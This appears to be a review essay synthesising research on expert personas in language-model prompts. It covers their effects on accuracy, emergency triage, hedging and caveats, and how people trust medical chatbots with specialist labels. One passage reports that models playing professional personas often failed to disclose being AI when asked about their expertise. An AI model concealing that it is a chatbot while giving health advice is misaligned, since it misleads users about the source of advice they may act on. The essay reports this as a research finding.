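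An expert persona can make an answer worse while making it look better, as an example from Hu and colleagues shows. They asked Mistral 7B for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, the model correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. With a mathematician persona, it answered that nine outcomes total less than 3. Over all ten math questions in that test, the persona lowered the average score from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10, as scored by a separate model. Yet when Mistral itself rated answers to another set of questions, it scored the mathematician's answers higher in 68 of 100 cases. Hu and colleagues think it gave higher scores to long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were correct.

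Accuracy is harder to establish on open-ended questions, because somebody has to judge the answers. In Ji and colleagues' study, whether personas raised or lowered correctness depended on which model judged the answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that roles did best on requests for advice, including in medicine, and worse on requests for explanations.

### Emergency and routine triage

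The strongest evidence that a persona can improve accuracy comes from triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used records of 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke. They added 201 routine cases based on patients' symptoms. The model had to decide whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care, or seek emergency care.

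They tested five models built for medicine: four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7, 8, 70 and 72 billion parameters, and Google's MedGemma 27B. A one-sentence system prompt told the model that it was an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse or a helpful assistant. Another condition used no persona.

On the stroke cases, the emergency physician and nurse personas raised accuracy by up to about 20 points and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by about as much. On the routine cases, they often lowered accuracy, by around 10 points, and worsened calibration. The paper's abstract calls the losses comparable to the gains, but by these figures the loss of accuracy was about half the gain.

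All the medical personas that Abdullahi and colleagues tested worked in an emergency department. A family doctor persona might have done better on the routine cases. So the experiment shows that an emergency role can reduce accuracy when the patient doesn't have an emergency, but not that medical roles in general do.

Abdullahi and colleagues measured calibration using the likelihoods that the model assigned to the letters A, B and C, not any confidence it stated. They rescaled the three likelihoods to add up to 1, then compared the resulting probabilities with how often the model was right. For instance, likelihoods of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 would become probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the model would count as 75% confident in A.

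A patient who uses a chatbot never sees those numbers, and they may not reflect the answer the patient gets, because the model sometimes writes a different letter from the one with the highest probability. On the routine cases, medical personas reduced agreement between the two letters by about 20 points in some of the smaller models.

Calibration might have improved without any change in confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident on average and gets 60% of the stroke cases right, a gap of 30 points. If a persona raises accuracy to 80% and doesn't change confidence, the gap shrinks to 10 points and ECE falls by 20. This would match the reported result, in which ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose.

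### Better judgment or a lower threshold

Abdullahi and colleagues found that medical personas raised accuracy for suspected stroke patients and lowered it for routine cases. An emergency persona might make a model better at recognizing strokes, or just quicker to send people to the emergency department. Many suspected stroke patients presumably need emergency care, so sending more of them there would raise accuracy even if the model were no better at telling who needs it. Doing the same with routine cases would lower accuracy. The medical personas did choose "emergency" more often, by up to 21 points in HuatuoGPT 7B.

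Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, show how to separate the two explanations. They treat triage as an estimate of the probability p that the patient has an emergency, followed by a decision about whether p is high enough to act on. Sending the patient to the emergency department is the better choice when

p × cost of a missed emergency > (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary visit

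which is the same as

p > cost of an unnecessary visit / (cost of an unnecessary visit + cost of a missed emergency)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Two doctors who both think a patient has a 30% chance of an emergency can therefore give opposite advice if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

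Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of an emergency in one prompt and for a recommendation in another, using 576 versions of doctor-written cases, 64 of them emergencies. The models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Fable 5, ranked the cases very well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. But their recommendations differed a lot because they applied different thresholds. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half.

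Unnecessary referrals would normally have increased if only the threshold for referral had moved, but they didn't. The model's default recommendations probably weren't fully consistent with its own probabilities, and the instruction may have made them more consistent. An emergency persona could have a similar effect, but Yamin and colleagues didn't test personas. Researchers could test this by asking the same model for probabilities with and without the persona. A better ranking of patients would mean the persona had improved the model's judgment, while a change in the recommendations alone would mean it had lowered the threshold.

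A lower threshold can still be useful. A doctor assessing a possible stroke should tolerate many false alarms, and a model that does the same will give those patients safer advice. But the lower threshold isn't evidence that the model knows more, and it isn't a reason to trust the same persona more on a question about a mild rash.

### Bold and cautious doctors

Abdullahi and colleagues also gave the emergency physician persona a bold or a cautious style. As one would expect, the cautious version chose "emergency" more often than the bold one in HuatuoGPT 72B (72% vs. 69% of cases), but it did so less often in MedGemma (85% vs. 87%). In three of the five models, both styles chose "emergency" more often than the plain emergency physician did, by up to 4 percentage points.

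They also divided the number of patients whose urgency the model overrated by the number whose urgency it underrated. For HuatuoGPT 72B, the cautious style raised this ratio from 0.01 to 0.14, but the model still underrated urgency about seven times for every time it overrated it. This is partly because stroke patients greatly outnumbered routine ones, so there were fewer chances to overrate urgency. For MedGemma and HuatuoGPT 8B, the bold style had the higher ratio.

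So developers can't rely on telling a model to be "cautious" to make it safer. In the earlier experiment by Xiong and colleagues, calling ChatGPT confident or cautious hardly changed the confidence it stated. In this study the adjectives did change decisions, but a developer would have to test the particular model to know in which direction. A cautious manner could mislead patients who took it to mean that the model was less likely to miss an emergency.

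Three clinicians, all co-authors, also compared pairs of answers without knowing which persona had produced them. On questions designed to draw out unsafe medical advice, they favoured the medical persona in 77.5% of the judgments in which they were at least 50% confident. But they had little confidence in 95.9% of their judgments about the reasoning behind triage decisions. Even experienced doctors found it hard to say which persona had reasoned better, so patients are unlikely to find it easier.

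It is reasonable to assume that an expert persona barely changes accuracy on general factual questions, and so that most of any confidence it adds is unearned. The stroke cases show that this assumption doesn't always hold. An emergency persona might deserve more confidence when advising someone with sudden weakness in one arm, and less when advising someone with a sore throat. To find out, a developer would have to test the persona on the kinds of cases its users bring and measure the confidence it expresses to them, which none of these experiments did.

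## Caveats and hedging in expert-persona advice

Expert personas rarely make answers more accurate, so it matters whether they add or remove warnings. Multiple-choice tests can't show this, because the model replies with only a single letter. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues compared full written answers and found that detailed expert personas seemed to add caveats. But they didn't count hedges, so it is unclear whether the main claims also became less certain.

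### Expert roles and answer quality

Xiao and colleagues used 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, covering 38 expert roles such as cardiologist and corporate lawyer. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question under four system prompts:

- No role: a neutral instruction.
- One-line expert: a sentence such as "You are an expert economist".
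- Closest role: a written role description, which software picked from a set of 38 because its text was closest in meaning to the question.
- Selected role: a description from the same set, which another model, Gemini Flash, picked from a shortlist of the closest ones.

Xiao and colleagues designed the role descriptions to go beyond a job title and encourage professional terminology and the communication style of each field. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers for six qualities on a five-point scale, without being shown which prompt had produced them. The table gives the average scores for four of these qualities.

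| System prompt | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 |
| One-line expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 |
| Closest role | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.780 |
| Selected role | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 |

Every expert prompt made the answers seem deeper and less clear. The one-line expert prompt raised depth and lowered clarity by about the same amount (0.18 points). The role descriptions added at most another 0.1 points of depth but roughly doubled the loss of clarity. The judge's accuracy ratings stayed flat under the one-line prompt and fell slightly under the role descriptions.

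Most of this is not visible in the overall averages because the gains and losses nearly cancel. The averages range only from 4.349 to 4.390, with "no role" highest. That ranking is doubtful, since "no role" and "selected role" are tied at 4.33 in a plain average of the six published scores.

Safety scores fell under the one-line expert prompt and rose under both kinds of role description. The fall of 0.067 points is small, equivalent to about one answer in fifteen losing a point, and the paper reports no significance test for it. If the difference is real, a bare job title can make answers less cautious while a detailed role makes them more cautious. One explanation is that a role description can include explicit instructions to be cautious. A description of a psychologist that mentions referring people in crisis would raise the safety score even if the role itself had no effect. The paper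 doesn't print the descriptions, so readers can't check how much caution they called for. The descriptions were also more specialized than the one-line prompts, which could have made a difference too.

Answers under the role descriptions were substantially longer, and Xiao and colleagues noticed that many had additional caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. This counts against the simple claim that expert framing removes caution. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because it rests on an informal reading of answers from one model, and longer answers have more room for caveats.

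Another problem is that a model assigned the scores. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge may favour long answers and professional vocabulary, which would inflate the depth score in particular. In the earlier study by Hu and colleagues, Mistral preferred a mathematician persona's answers even though the persona did worse at math. Patients might also judge the clarity and safety of the answers differently from Claude Haiku.

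### Requests for advice and requests for explanation

Caveats are more useful in some answers than in others. Someone who reports three days of chest pain needs to know when to get help, but warnings would get in the way for someone who asks how higher interest rates reduce inflation and mostly needs a clear explanation.

The overall scores fit this. On 850 requests for advice, answers under the selected roles averaged 4.403, compared with 4.376 for no role. On 284 requests for explanation, they averaged 4.319, compared with 4.435 for no role. (These add up to 1,134 questions, six short of the total.) The loss on explanations was about four times the gain on advice. The two conditions scored nearly the same overall only because three quarters of the questions asked for advice.

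Roles also helped most in medicine and psychology, the two fields where people tend to want advice. The selected roles beat no role by 0.063 points in medicine and 0.056 in psychology, while answers without a role scored highest in finance, law, science and technology. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people with medical and psychological questions value structured caution. That may be right, but the average includes the judge's safety score, so a few extra referrals to a doctor could produce some of the gain without improving the advice itself.

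### Counting hedges, boosters and caveats

The obvious way to find out whether a persona makes answers more or less cautious is to count hedges and phrases that strengthen a claim. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives "I am sure that you misunderstood this paragraph" as an example of a strengthened claim.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used lists of three kinds of words, and found fewer hedges in models' arguments than in people's. Besides hedges, it counted boosters, which intensify a statement ("very"), and maximizers, which push it to the limit ("completely"). Because longer texts contain more of everything, researchers divide by length:

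density = 100 × (number of listed words / total number of words)

A 200-word answer with six hedges has a hedge density of 3 per 100 words. Correcting for length in this way would be essential for the answers Xiao and colleagues collected, because the answers given under role descriptions were longer.

Word lists misclassify some words, though. The booster list in the persuasion study included "so", "right", "too", "much" and "well", which often have nothing to do with certainty, so the researchers considered its results less reliable. A count also treats all hedges as equal, although they can convey very different levels of confidence. In one set of ratings, "almost certain" corresponds to a probability of about 92%, "probably" to 69% and "about even" to 51%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead gives each hedge its own range of perceived confidence.

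A more basic problem is that a count ignores which statement the hedge applies to. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a sore, swollen calf after a long flight. Here are two invented answers:

- Without a persona: "It's probably a pulled muscle. Rest the leg for a few days."
- As a doctor: "You have pulled a muscle. Rest the leg for a few days. See a doctor if the swelling seems to be spreading or if you might be pregnant, and go to an emergency room if you become short of breath."

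The doctor's answer adds three caveats, which are good ones because the real cause could be a blood clot. It also has two hedges ("seems" and "might") instead of one ("probably"). But both are in the caveats, so the diagnosis itself is now stated with more certainty. Hedge density falls from 8.3 per 100 words (one in 12) to 5 (two in 40), which matches the change in the diagnosis, but only because the answer is longer. If the doctor had also written "It's probably a pulled muscle", the density would still have fallen, to about 7.

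The caveats might well protect this patient, who will know to get help if they become short of breath. But if the symptoms stay the same, the patient has less reason to ask a doctor about them than someone who read the shorter answer, because the patient has been told that the cause is a pulled muscle.

Advice can also contain hedges without being any more open to other conclusions. Yuan, Han and colleagues tested this in *What Did They Mean?* (2026) by asking GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash about ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor who had suddenly turned cold. In 63 of 72 answers, the models used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but still organized the answer around one favoured explanation. The other nine left the question open. For instance, Gemini hedged about why a friend hadn't repaid a debt, then recommended a direct conversation that made sense mainly if the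 friend had forgotten. Counting hedging words would have classed most of these answers as cautious. The exact share is uncertain because one researcher coded all the answers, and it might change with expert personas, which none of the prompts assigned.

### Faithful hedging

More hedging isn't always better. A model that hedges everything gives its users no help in deciding what to check. In *MetaFaith* (2025), Liu, Yona and colleagues study whether hedging is faithful, meaning that a model's wording matches its own uncertainty. They measure it as follows:

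1. Split an answer into its separate claims.
2. Have another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score how decisively the answer states each claim, from 0 to 1.
3. Ask the original model the same question 20 more times. The share of new answers that agree with a claim is the model's confidence in it.
4. Compare the two:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

For example, GPT-4o mini wrongly named A.R. Rahman as the producer of the film *Yuva*, with no hedge. Its decisiveness was 1.0, but its confidence, estimated from repeated answers, was only 0.40, so its faithfulness was 0.40. When asked about a screenwriter, the model answered "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar". This was also wrong, but the hedge showed the user that the model was unsure. Its decisiveness was 0.25 and its confidence 0.10, for a faithfulness of 0.85.

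This method would catch the problem with the swollen calf because it scores the diagnosis separately from the caveats. But a model that wrongly approves ibuprofen with warfarin every time, without hedging, gets a perfect score because it is consistent. The method can also penalize an honest answer. GPT-4o mini wrote that the author of a book called *The New Troy* was uncertain, and nearly all its repeated answers agreed. The method treated this as high confidence in a weakly worded claim and gave it a faithfulness score of 0.35, although the model evidently couldn't identify the author and its wording reflected that.

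Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, averaging the results so that every level of confidence counted equally. Under this scoring, a model that never hedges gets 0.5. When not asked to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and many stated nearly everything decisively, even when their repeated answers disagreed. So answers to short factual questions may contain few hedges for a persona to remove. A simple instruction to hedge when unsure improved most models' scores, but the best wording varied from model to model.

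They also added a personality to that instruction and tested it on five models. One prompt described the model as "shy and bashful" and told it to be hesitant when unsure. Average faithfulness fell from 0.59 to 0.55 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.57 to 0.54 for GPT-4o mini, rose from 0.58 to 0.62 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and didn't change for two Llama models. The prompt therefore seems to have changed how some models hedged.

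These scores measure how well a model's wording matches its confidence, not how much it hedges. A model loses points if it hedges answers it is sure of or doesn't hedge answers it is unsure of. Because the prompt explicitly asked for hedging, Gemini more likely lost points by hedging too much, but the scores alone can't confirm that. The explicit request also means the result can't be used to isolate the effect of shyness.

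Another prompt had the model invent a persona suited to expressing uncertainty and then answer as that persona. With GPT-4o mini, this raised faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.69 on questions about lesser-known people and works, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.39 on a set that included unanswerable questions. A developer who tested this prompt only on ordinary questions would have missed the drop.

The most successful prompts in the study resemble an expert persona, but the expertise is in judging one's own certainty. They describe the model as having "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning it can tell how sure it is, and give it a list of hedges with matching probabilities. On the questions about lesser-known people and works, these prompts raised GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.75, while the list alone raised it to 0.69 at most. Across the four models compared, adding the description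 raised faithfulness by 0.03 to 0.07 points more than the list alone. The description presumably gave the model no new ability, but unlike a job title, it directed the model's attention to its own uncertainty.

Three graduate students preferred the answers from these prompts to those from the simple instruction in 83% of comparisons. They were specialists in language technology and knew the aims of the study, so ordinary users might react differently.

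Models have trouble choosing words that match a level of confidence, even when they don't have to judge their own. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, nine models, including GPT-5.4, described simulated predictions by choosing from fixed lists of phrases, such as "very likely" or "somewhat uncertain". They usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but the phrases didn't reliably get stronger as the numbers rose, especially when the models were describing uncertainty. Giving the models the key figures directly didn't solve this. Their choice could also depend on the subject of the prediction, such as cancer or restaurant recommendations. So a persona might make a model more willing to express doubt without making it better at expressing the right amount.

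### Hedge counts under expert personas

Counts of hedges with and without an expert persona are hard to find, and the closest studies measure vocabulary or refusals instead. *As X, Do Y* (2026) counts words typical of each persona, such as "diagnosis" for doctors and "liability" for lawyers. A model given a persona could use more of these words while hedging more, less or just as much. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) measured how often seven models refused to answer with each of 162 personas and with no persona. Refusal rates varied between professions in every model, but the models differed in which professions they refused. Refusals also don't measure hedging, because a refusal makes no claim that could be hedged.

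Some experiments on chatbot personality set the level of hedging in the prompt. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) used authoritative chatbots to study how personality affects users' decisions, and instructed them to use fewer expressions of uncertainty. This makes sense for an experiment about users, but it can't show whether an authoritative role would reduce hedging without that instruction.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It covers advice on quitting smoking from six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers searched 2,880 answers for 20 phrases that hedge or defer to someone else, and separately for phrases such as "talk to your doctor". But the personas belonged to the users, such as a 40-year-old pulmonologist who smoked in secret and an office manager with no medical background, so the study concerns how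 models respond to experts rather than how they write when playing one. In five of the six models, users who claimed expertise received fewer facts than novices did.

The same method would work for a model's own persona with a few changes. The method counts each phrase at most once and doesn't correct for answer length, which matters because Gemini's answers averaged about 1,120 words and Claude's about 195. The list of hedges would also need to exclude deferrals, which are closer to caveats.

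If a persona makes a model write like the professionals in its training text, the effect on hedging should depend on how those professionals write. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) analysed clinicians' edits to the output of software that drafts medical notes from the conversation at a patient's appointment. Across products from two companies, the edits raised the number of hedges from 6,990 to 10,381. Some of that rise could come from longer text, but a separate score for the direction of the edits also showed a shift towards uncertainty. However, a medical note and a reply to a worried stranger have different purposes, and an instruction like "You are an experienced doctor" doesn't specify which the model should imitate.

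Expert personas clearly tend to remove one caveat, the statement that the adviser is an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked models to explain where their expertise came from. They disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of answers when given no persona or an explicit AI assistant persona, but in 36.2% when given professional personas. The same model could disclose it up to 69 percentage points more often as a financial advisor than as a neurosurgeon. A patient could therefore get careful warnings about symptoms from an "experienced neurosurgeon" that doesn't mention being a chatbot when asked about its training.

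## Telling people that the chatbot is a medical specialist

Experiments have had mixed results on whether a specialist label makes people trust a chatbot more. Calling a chatbot an "AI nurse" didn't raise trust in a large American experiment, but calling one a professional medical model did in a smaller Chinese one. Neither experiment tested whether people follow wrong advice. An experiment with health workers in India did, and the workers were much better at rejecting errors when the chatbot spoke for the health department.

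### The "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Landrum and colleagues ran their experiment in July 2025 with 1,502 US adults. Each participant read three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice: whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze one's eggs to have children later. The adviser in all three was either Nurse Dobson (a licensed nurse answering through an online patient portal), an "AI nurse", or ChatGPT. ChatGPT was described as not built for clinical use, which should have sharpened the contrast with the AI nurse.

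| Adviser | Credibility of advice (1–5) | Patient should take it (1–4) | Competence of adviser (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

The first two columns are averages for the cholesterol and chest pain conversations. The human nurse scored significantly higher than both AI advisers on all three measures. The AI nurse scored slightly lower than ChatGPT, but none of the differences between them were significant.

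The study was large enough to rule out all but a tiny benefit from labelling the chatbot a nurse. The published confidence intervals imply that the AI nurse's advice was between 0.21 points less credible and 0.05 points more credible than ChatGPT's, while the human nurse's advantage over the AI nurse was 0.40 points. Participants hadn't overlooked the label either, because the researchers removed everyone who couldn't correctly identify the adviser.

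Landrum and colleagues had expected the specialist description to help, and they suggest three reasons why it didn't. Each participant saw only one adviser, so nobody could compare the AI nurse with ChatGPT. ChatGPT is also famous and may benefit from its reputation, whereas the AI nurse was new. Finally, people may already believe that general-purpose chatbots know a lot about medicine. If so, reading that ChatGPT wasn't built for clinical use might not lower their opinion of it much unless they were explicitly warned that it makes mistakes.

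The study's data give little support to the familiarity explanation. If familiarity had helped ChatGPT, people with more experience of generative AI should have rated it higher relative to the AI nurse. The study found no significant sign of this in ratings of competence or benevolence. This isn't conclusive, because the question about experience covered all generative AI tools, and someone who has never used ChatGPT may still know its reputation.

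The first explanation would be easy to test by showing people both advisers. The answer would matter more in an app store, where people see specialist and general chatbots side by side, than in a clinic that offers patients only one chatbot.

### Advice that sounds wrong

About half of the participants read intuitive advice on cholesterol and chest pain, such as cutting down on saturated fat or getting emergency care immediately. The others read counterintuitive advice, which endorsed full-fat dairy alongside fewer carbohydrates for cholesterol and recommended treating acid reflux for chest pain, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers intended both kinds of advice to be accurate.

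Counterintuitive advice had an average credibility rating of 3.12, compared with 3.46 for intuitive advice. The gap was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest pain, where a mistake could be fatal. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the content of advice matters more than its source, but this depends on the measure. In credibility ratings, the gap between the human nurse and the AI nurse (0.40) was slightly larger than the gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice (0.34). In ratings of whether the patient should take the advice, the gap between the nurses (0.16) was smaller than the gap between the two kinds of advice (0.28).

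Counterintuitive advice lost about as much credibility whichever of the three advisers gave it. If people defer to a title, the effect should be clearest when the advice sounds wrong. The loss should then have been smaller for the nurse, because someone who trusts a nurse's expertise has a reason to accept surprising advice from a nurse that they wouldn't accept from a general chatbot. Participants apparently considered both the source and the plausibility of the advice, but didn't use the source to settle their doubts about the content.

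Expectations can also lead people to choose worse advice. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhea and a tension headache. Both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis, but one followed clinical guidelines and the other recommended treatments that doctors in India often overprescribe, such as antibiotics for the cold. Most participants preferred the second chatbot. Another 100 people saw the guideline advice with a short explanation, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, and preferences shifted towards that advice. Neither chatbot had a specialist label, so the study can't show whether a label would have worked as well as the explanation.

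All the advice in the nurse experiment was accurate, so the experiment can't show whether people defer to incorrect advice. A participant who doubted the reassuring advice about chest pain was wrong only because the researchers had made sure the advice was right. In real life, the same doubt could protect someone from a chatbot's mistake. Landrum and colleagues acknowledge that clearly incorrect advice might produce a different pattern.

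### People who distrust doctors

The AI nurse label may have influenced some participants. Landrum and colleagues measured medical skepticism with four statements, including "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More skeptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but skepticism was not significantly correlated with the perceived competence of ChatGPT (−0.04) or the human nurse (−0.08). The paper's abstract says that skeptics saw the human nurse as less competent, but the nonsignificant correlation does not support this. Skeptics did rate the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13).

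Landrum and colleagues consider this their most important result. They suggest that skeptics want medical knowledge that doesn't come from the medical establishment. The AI nurse appears to offer that. ChatGPT lacks medical specialization, and the human nurse belongs to the establishment. If they are right, a specialist label could be most persuasive to people who are unlikely to check the advice with a doctor. But a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings, and the analysis was exploratory, so another study should confirm the pattern before anyone relies on it.

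The effect of a label might also depend on the user's medical knowledge. In *Bridging the health literacy gap through AI chatbot design* (2025), cues that presented a chatbot as a female doctor increased emotional trust only among people with low health literacy, who have trouble finding and understanding health information. A label could therefore have no effect on average but still influence the people least able to judge the advice.

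### Human and AI labels on the same advice

The human nurse's advantage fits an earlier result in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024). In two experiments with a total of 2,280 people, everyone read the same four answers to questions about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers and a physician edited them. Participants were told that the author was a physician, an AI chatbot, or a physician and AI together.

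In the first experiment, with 1,050 people, the physician label raised ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations and empathy by 0.27, compared with the AI label. The second, with 1,230 people in the United Kingdom, found the same pattern. Its participants were also more willing to follow advice with the physician label than advice with either label that mentioned AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. The labels didn't affect how easy people found the answers to understand, so participants weren't marking AI down on everything.

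Adding a physician to the AI label didn't significantly improve the ratings of reliability or empathy. As with the AI nurse, medical credentials did little for advice that people associated with AI. An association with AI can also lower people's opinions of human doctors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, even if the AI was only for administration. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 for administrative AI and to 3.16 for diagnostic AI.

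However, labels may affect ratings more than they affect what people do. At the end of their second experiment, Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the fictional service said to have provided the answers. The share who saved it was 19.3% for the physician, 18.5% for the AI chatbot and 22.9% for the combination. Neither of the last two differed significantly from the physician. People who save a link are curious about the service but might still ignore its advice. Still, this was the only choice the experiment recorded apart from ratings, and there was no sign of a bias against AI in it.

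Evidence from politics is similar. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured people's support for a policy before and after they read a message about it. Some saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The AI label didn't make the message less persuasive.

### DocAI and ChatAI

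*Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a professional label did make a difference. In December 2025, 491 people in China each read about one of two invented systems: ChatAI, described as a general-purpose chatbot, or DocAI, described as designed and trained specifically for medical consultation. They also read a message that emphasized either the benefits or the risks of asking AI about health, and a report from an earlier user who had found the system better or worse than expected. They then rated their attitude towards using the system, their intention to use it, and how risky it seemed on seven-point scales.

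The professional label improved all three ratings on average. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor explains once the effects of the other factors are set aside. For the label, it was 0.053 for attitude, 0.029 for intention and 0.047 for perceived risk. These correspond to differences of roughly 0.47, 0.35 and 0.44 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the advantage of a physician over AI in the study by Reis and colleagues. The earlier user's report had a larger effect than the label on every measure.

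The label reliably improved attitude ratings in only one of the four combinations of message and report. When the message emphasized risks and the earlier user was pleasantly surprised, DocAI scored 1.21 points higher than ChatAI. The next table gives the label's effect on the other two ratings, in points, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Message about AI | Earlier user's report | Change in intention to use | Change in perceived risk |
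|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Worse than expected | +0.31 | −0.14 |
| Benefits | Better than expected | +0.42 | −0.51 |
| Risks | Worse than expected | −0.03 | −0.52 |
| Risks | Better than expected | +0.92 | −0.27 |

The margin of error is around 0.4 points for each change in intention and 0.3 for each change in risk. The third row is the most worrying. These participants had just read that AI can miss warning signs and that an earlier user was disappointed with this system. The professional label didn't make them keener to use it, but it still made the system seem about half a point less risky. The averages are more trustworthy than the differences between rows, because the interactions behind those differences were small and the one for intention was only just significant.

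Participants never used either system or saw its answers, so Liu and Zhang measured how a label affects people's expectations. Those expectations could influence which app someone downloads, but the study doesn't show whether the person would accept the app's advice.

An early study of a doctor persona also had a positive result, though with only eleven participants. *Applying the Persona of User's Family Member and the Doctor* (Hwang, Baek and colleagues, 2020) describes three health chatbots built for people in South Korea with metabolic syndrome, a group of conditions that raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes. One chatbot imitated the participant's own doctor, another imitated a family member, and the third was neutral. Participants tried all three and trusted the doctor version most. One participant said that the basic content was the same but that an expert-like chatbot inspired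 more faith.

The study tested more than a label. The doctor chatbot had its own name and a recognizable face, and the real doctor had rewritten its messages in their own style. Participants knew this doctor, so their trust from real appointments may have carried over to the chatbot, which wouldn't happen with a generic "AI doctor". The published statistics suggest that the analysis treated the 33 ratings as if they came from 33 different people.

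### Why the results may differ

The American and Chinese experiments most likely conflict because only the American participants saw any advice. The Chinese participants had little to judge DocAI by except its description and one user's opinion, whereas the Americans could consider whether the AI nurse's advice made sense, and the results for counterintuitive advice show that they did. A label probably influences people most before they have anything else to judge a chatbot by.

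The comparison also differed, since ChatGPT has a reputation and ChatAI was an invented name, so DocAI didn't have to compete with a famous product. The specialist labels weren't equivalent either. "AI nurse" might remind people of a real nurse and make the AI seem like a poor substitute, while "professional model" describes a specialized tool. Jin and Eastin (2025), in *Towards more trusted virtual physicians*, tested chatbots that resembled a doctor, a layperson or a plain bot. They report a contrast between the layperson and the other two, so looking like a doctor may have had little advantage over looking like a machine.

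The studies also measured different outcomes, attitude towards using a system and the credibility of a particular piece of advice. But Landrum and colleagues also asked about the adviser's general competence and found no benefit from the specialist label. The difference in outcomes therefore can't easily explain the whole conflict, although participants rated competence after reading three conversations.

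Finally, about 93% of the Chinese participants had used AI for health information, while 29% of the Americans had never used generative AI. The countries also have different health systems, and people may have different reasons to trust or distrust a doctor. Nobody has run the same experiment in both countries, so we can't tell how much these differences matter. A simpler first step would be to give people the DocAI and ChatAI descriptions, show only half of them an answer, and test whether seeing an answer shrinks the label's advantage.

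### Right and wrong advice under different labels

Testing whether a label makes people follow wrong advice requires varying both the label and the correctness of the advice. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) did this with 118 students, who answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. The students received advice from a GPT model, labelled as either an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert", and could then change their answers. Neither the label nor the correctness of the advice significantly affected how much weight they gave it. So the students couldn't reliably filter out wrong advice, but the "expert" label didn't make this noticeably worse. Because the supposed expert was human, the experiment doesn't test the effect of labelling an AI as a specialist.

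Health advice produced a very different result. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) tested 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The women support mothers and newborns in their villages and had done so for about 15 years on average. Each saw four mock chatbot answers, some correct and some incorrect, and said whether she would follow each one. The chatbot spoke for the state health department, for health workers in the area generally, for one fellow health worker, or for nobody in particular.

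The counts below come from the published percentages and combine routine questions with more difficult situations.

| The chatbot spoke for | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Nobody in particular | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Local health workers | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| One fellow health worker | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |

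The workers rejected almost all of the health department's errors and accepted most of its correct advice, which is not what we would expect if people simply deferred to authority. They accepted nearly everything that came from a fellow worker. In interviews, some said the official tone made them slow down and compare the advice with their training, whereas the friendly version felt like a colleague confirming what they already did.

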